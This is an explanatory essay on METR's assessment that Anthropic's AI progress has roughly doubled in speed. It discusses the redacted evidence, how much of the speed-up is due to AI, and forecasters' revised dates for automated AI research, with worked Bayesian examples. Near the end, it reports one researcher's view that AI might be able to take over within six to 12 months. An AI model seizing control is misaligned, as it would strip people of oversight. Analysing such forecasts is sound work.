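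METR was estimating the present, but like forecasters, its staff had to use judgement to combine many kinds of evidence, none of which gave the answer directly.

### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on the project from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's longer list of material, which includes measurements from separate stages of training, Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work, and forecasts of a future model's results. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models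 for the project.

Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR had scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try them. METR also learned when each model became available to most employees, which is the date needed to measure progress per year. Outsiders usually date a model by its public release, but that can come well after staff have started using it, and some models are never released.

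### The ratio of two slopes

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called AECI. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The last year had therefore brought about two years' worth of progress at the old rate.

Mowshowitz writes that with released models alone, someone could still argue that Mythos Preview was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same. Adding the unreleased internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made that argument much less plausible.

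| Version of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9x |
| 95% confidence interval for the main analysis | 1.5x to 2.8x |
| Range across other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4x |

The confidence interval in the second row accounts for noise in the data, but not for uncertainty about the method of analysis. The third row shows that other methods METR tried gave estimates ranging from almost no acceleration to nearly a threefold one.

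METR offered two explanations for the drop to 1.4x. Anthropic's older scores may have understated its models' ability, or Anthropic may have tuned its models to benchmarks less than its rivals did. The first would weaken the headline result, because any error in the earlier rate changes the ratio. If Anthropic's models had been improving 20% faster than the old scores showed, the headline 1.9x would fall to about 1.6x.

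The index has also changed. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* reports that Anthropic scored Opus 4.8 on 11 evaluations, down from 25 for earlier releases, and that the published values for older models shifted slightly. METR adds that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated. With fewer tests, many of them nearly solved, the index gives a less reliable slope for the period in which METR found the acceleration.

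METR's time horizons allow a rough comparison. Their latest doubling time, compared with Greenblatt's figures for earlier years, implies that recent progress is 1.7 times as fast as in 2024 but only 1.2 times as fast as in 2025. These figures cover all developers, so they fit the table's 1.4x better than its 1.9x. However, METR has changed its tasks twice since then, and Kinniment and colleagues warned on 20 November that the abilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

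The headline figure of "about twice" is an all-things-considered estimate, not the result of any one of these calculations. Most of the METR staff on the project judged that the pace had probably about doubled, but said they would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3x or 3x. They had also seen evidence that they considered more informative than the index but could not publish, so the estimate's closeness to 1.9x does not mean that it came from the index.

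### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but called this substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed when progress first sped up in late 2025. AI was not yet making highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers described "signs of life".

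The acceleration alone can't establish that AI caused it. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index began growing 90% faster in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. So progress has nearly doubled in speed once before, and a new way of training models is enough to explain it. METR's baseline begins in March 2024, so almost all of it falls in the faster period. This makes a further doubling more impressive, but a second improvement in training methods could also have produced one.

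Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, tested the attribution by asking how much AI would have to help researchers to double the pace of progress. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. Her calculation has three steps:

1. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, and growth in training compute has not sped up. Algorithms must therefore improve two to three times as fast as before.
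2. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour must increase by the square of that factor, or four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months the required increase is higher still, perhaps about tenfold.

Anthropic's staff were reporting an uplift of about 12x, which Cotra thought matched her tenfold estimate surprisingly well. The match is weaker than it looks, because she also considered substantially higher or lower figures plausible. In spring, Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, had put the uplift needed for the same doubling at about 5x, and thought the AI Futures Project's model implied about 8x. The staff reports are also loose evidence, because they came from informal Slack polls that employees answered with emoji.

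### Conclusions without their evidence

Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public. METR says it could state its main conclusions freely but that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did this because the information could speed up other AI developers. METR published a table of what it could not describe, which includes estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Cotra adds that the redactions include METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI.

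An outsider can therefore check the index, but not how much of the acceleration is due to AI. A careful reader might prefer the 1.4x estimate and think AI explains half of the acceleration. Splitting the acceleration in proportion on a logarithmic scale then gives 1.4^0.5, meaning AI is making progress about 1.2 times as fast. The same method gives 2^0.8, or about 1.7, with METR's central figures. Both results are compatible with the public data, so the only reason to prefer the second is trust in METR's judgement.

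One reason for that trust is that METR controlled its own conclusions. Another is that, by Mowshowitz's account, its team had not expected substantial acceleration, so it was probably not looking for support for an existing view. But METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety.

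Outsiders can't see the redacted evidence, so they can only decide how far to trust the people who have seen it. Full publication would have let them dispute specific evidence, but it would not have ended the argument. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it.

Anthropic's public August risk report said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said this was more likely too high than too low, though the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated that one of the private indicators implied 1.97. The public wording was compatible with 1.97 but equally with 1.3, so readers could not tell how close the estimate was to 2.

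The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Cotra thought Anthropic had crossed it by November. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, the company said it had met the threshold, citing what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

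### From 1.7x to 2027

On the same day, Lifland and colleagues published their response, warning that they had written it quickly and might have made modelling errors. They took METR's figures to mean that AI was now progressing 1.7 times as fast as in the past. Two calculations come close to this number. The 2^0.8 above is 1.74, and 80% of the index's 0.9 gain is 0.72, which added to 1 gives 1.72.

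The uncertainty about the overall acceleration carries over to AI's contribution. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration on the logarithmic scale, its contribution is about 1.2x when the overall acceleration is 1.3x, and 2.4x when it is 3x. So 1.7x is the middle of a range that runs from a modest effect to a very large one, before allowing for any doubt about the 80%.

Even so, the figure shocked the AI Futures Project. In August, Kokotajlo's forecast was the most aggressive on the team, yet his version of the model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7x or more in November. A speed-up that large put the world five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario on this measure. Kokotajlo had also given the SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Now all the authors thought the SAR was likely to arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They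 gave a 35% to 65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) would arrive before 2028, and said METR's assessment was the largest single reason for the change.

They supported the new forecast with several simple calculations.

| Method | What it extends | SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | The recent rate at which AI is getting better at choosing and interpreting experiments | July or September 2027 |
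| Labour uplift | Staff reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | Anthropic's graph of how much of its research work AI can do | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per ECI point | The growing benefit to research from each point on the index | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's toy model | Progress after AI research starts to feed on itself | Some time in 2027 |

The two dates for research taste depend on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in its inputs. The two dates for uplift per ECI point depend on how much AI was helping a year ago. The date is December if the staff reports are accurate and AI was already helping then, but July if it gave no meaningful help, because its contribution must have grown faster to reach today's level. Davidson's model puts superintelligence about a year away, on the assumption that better software can keep accelerating progress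 without more chips.

Several of these methods leave out the speedup from further automation, so their dates could be too late. On the other hand, staff may exaggerate how much AI helps them. The agreement between the methods is weaker support than agreement between five independent estimates would be, because the methods draw on overlapping evidence from one company. For example, if much of Anthropic's recent progress came from a training method that it can use only once, most of the dates will be too early.

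### Keeping the futures that fit

Lifland and colleagues also went back to the simulated futures from their full model. In most of them, AI was speeding up progress less by November than METR's figures implied. The team discarded those futures and looked at when the SAR arrived in the rest.

If the computer generates 10,000 futures with Kokotajlo's inputs, fewer than 400 will have an acceleration of at least 1.7x in November 2026. Filtering discards the rest and uses the remaining futures as the new forecast. Nobody has to adjust an input by hand, because the remaining futures come from combinations of inputs that could have produced the new observation, and those combinations determine the later dates. This is the same as conditioning on an event in probability theory, provided that the true future is of a kind the model can generate.

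The median date for the SAR in the surviving futures was February 2027, three months after the report. This was earlier than the simple extrapolations suggested, partly because these futures included further acceleration from automation, and partly because AI already had good research taste in most of them. In the median case, its taste matched that of a median human researcher by September 2026.

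That last detail gives a reason to doubt the result. METR found in its tests that AI was weak on tasks that depend on judgement, and METR staff at Anthropic found that AI could not yet contribute much on its own to the most important parts of training. Neither finding measures research taste directly, but the surviving futures may reach 1.7x for the wrong reason. If the true cause was better coding, a future that reaches 1.7x through research taste will be too close to full automation.

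The forecast moved later when the selected futures also had to have a speed-up of 1.2x in May 2026. In a typical future selected on the November figure alone, the speed-up was still below 1.2x in May and then grew very quickly to reach 1.7x. The speed-up grew more slowly in the futures that also fit the May figure, so they take longer to reach the SAR.

Filtering also treats an uncertain estimate as exact. Suppose the model's original forecast for November was a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centred on 1.25x, with 4% of it above 1.7x. Suppose also that METR's range of 1.2x to 2.4x for AI's contribution is an 80% interval centred on 1.7x. Combining the two with Bayes' rule gives a best estimate of about 1.4x, so someone who trusted the model would conclude that METR's estimate was probably too high. Keeping only the futures near 1.7x relies on the model's forecast of what happens next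 but ignores the low probability it gave to 1.7x having happened by November.

### Lowering trust in the model

The other response to an event with a 4% probability is to conclude that the model is probably wrong. Suppose a forecaster gives the model 80% of the weight and a rival 20%. The rival gives a 30% chance to the acceleration that occurred. The new weight on the first model is

(0.8 × 0.04) / (0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.30) = 0.032 / 0.092 ≈ 35%

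The forecaster should now put most of the weight on the rival model. It also gave the event a low probability, but one 7.5 times as high as the first model's. How much weight the rival should get depends on how good it is and how much the forecaster trusted the first model beforehand.

| Model's weight before | Rival's probability for the event | Model's weight after |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 30% | 35% |
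| 80% | 10% | 62% |
| 95% | 30% | 72% |

These figures assume that the event certainly happened. The evidence against the model is weaker if METR might have reported the acceleration when it was not real. If METR would report an acceleration with 80% probability when it was real and 15% when it was not, the weight in the first row falls only to about 67%.

Filtering and doubt can lead to quite different forecasts. Suppose the first model's surviving futures give a 90% chance of the SAR by the end of 2027. In the rival model, AI speeds up research early but computing power for experiments then runs short, and the chance is 40%. After the same observation, a forecaster who only filters ends at 90%, while one who also lowers the first model's weight to 35% ends at about 58%. Both still think the SAR is more likely than not to arrive by the end of 2027, but the second would be much less surprised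 if it didn't.

Lifland and colleagues published the filtered results and also looked for reasons the model had been wrong, trying different inputs and changes to its structure. They called this analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusions. The first possible reason they listed concerned coding by AI that is close to the Automated Coder. This is plausible because the model had allowed large gains in coding to produce only small gains in research speed.

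Davidson, who had earlier derived an AI forecast from Laplace's rule, examined each link in the feedback loop separately in *Updates from METR report* (2026).

| Link | His revision |
|---|---|
| More capable AI supplies more research labour | Much stronger than he had thought |
| More labour produces more research, despite limited computing power | Slightly stronger |
| More research makes AI more capable | A bit stronger |

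The links are alternative explanations for the same faster progress, so someone who doubts that AI has supplied much extra labour has to explain it in another way, perhaps by deciding that research now yields more than it used to. Davidson notes another possible explanation, that hiring or computing power for experiments may also have grown faster. He thought METR's assessment strongly supported earlier dates for automating AI research. But he was less confident than the AI Futures Project that progress would then keep accelerating, because a shortage of computing power could still limit it.

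### Too late or too much

Mowshowitz had a different complaint, that people should have made many of these revisions to their forecasts months earlier. Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing rapid internal progress for some time, and by his account the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had included an estimated speed-up of at least 1.5x about six weeks before METR reported. Greenblatt had expected only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year.

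Moving to METR's estimate should have changed little for a forecaster who had already accepted 1.5x. But companies have reasons to make their technology sound impressive, and the AI Futures Project had made its last forecast in August, before that system card. Waiting for an outside group with access to internal data before believing the larger claims was reasonable, but giving them almost no weight until then was less so. A forecaster who thought METR had a fair chance of confirming the companies' account should have moved partway towards it in advance.

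Mowshowitz also worried that some people were now going too far. He put the chance of a SAR in 2027 at not far under 50%, and said he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. His disagreement with the AI Futures Project was therefore less about the probability than about whether to expect a SAR in 2027 by default. He reported that other forecasters had also changed their views. By his account, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thought AI might be able to take over within six to 12 months.

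Tadepalli (2026) made a fuller case against the new dates in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, published on 22 November. He had earlier written an explainer that largely supported METR's findings, but became less comfortable with it on reflection. His main doubt concerned the computing power used for experiments. METR had ruled out faster growth only in the computing power used for final training runs.

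Greenblatt's formula for the speed of progress can include this extra factor. Let L be the uplift to researchers, and let E be the company's computing power for experiments compared with its usual trend:

speed of AI progress = ⅔ × L^0.55 × E^0.45 + ⅓

If AI gives no help and E is 2, progress is 1.24 times as fast, which matches Tadepalli's figure. Doubling the speed of progress requires an uplift of 5.3x without extra computing power, but only 3x if E is 2. Tadepalli thinks a company would naturally give more computing power to researchers who had become more productive, so he expects the extra computing power to matter roughly as much as the uplift itself.

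AI would still be part of the cause in that case, since it made the extra experiments worth running. But a company can move computing power from other work to experiments only until it runs out of other work to cut, so an acceleration that came largely from such a move would be a poor basis for extending the trend over the next year.

His second argument used the staff's own claims. By his calculation, an uplift of 7x would mean that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its computing power for experiments, than give up its best models. He doubted that its researchers would agree. When OpenAI asked its own staff a similar question, the median researcher said they would give up 30% of the team's computing power or 40% of its members to keep the best current AI rather than go back to GPT-5.2. In the formula, losing 30% of computing power corresponds to an uplift of (1/0.7)^(0.45/0.55),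 or about 1.3x, which speeds up overall progress by only 10% to 12%.

The survey is better than the emoji polls because respondents have to name something they would give up. But its baseline is GPT-5.2, which was already useful, so it leaves out part of AI's total effect. It also covers OpenAI, which may be benefiting less than Anthropic. Tadepalli himself expects the true uplift to be higher than 1.3x. Still, the gap between 1.3x and 12x is far too wide for the choice of comparison alone to explain, and it shows how little anyone outside the companies knows about the uplift these forecasts depend on.

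He also pointed to Google DeepMind, whose new Gemini models had caught up with the leaders in public tests. If a company's progress depended mainly on the strength of the AI it used internally, a company that was behind should have fallen further behind. This evidence is modest because DeepMind may also have been using strong unreleased models, or may have made up the difference in other ways.

Tadepalli's objection to the TED-AI forecast doesn't depend on any of these numbers. Automating AI research might not quickly lead to an AI that outperforms experts in every field, because other fields may need data that researchers can't produce inside an AI company. METR did not study that step, so its assessment is no reason for someone who in October expected progress to stall there to change their mind, even if they accept that a SAR is close.

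The earliest of the new dates can soon be tested, though only weakly. The filtered model's median for the SAR is February 2027, so it gives a 50% chance that none will exist at the end of that month. Suppose a rival model puts that chance at 98%. If no SAR arrives by then, a forecaster who gave the filtered model 35% of the weight and the rival the rest should lower the filtered model's weight to about 22%. That would be a meaningful drop, but a supporter of the model could fairly answer that it had put the chance of this outcome at 50%.
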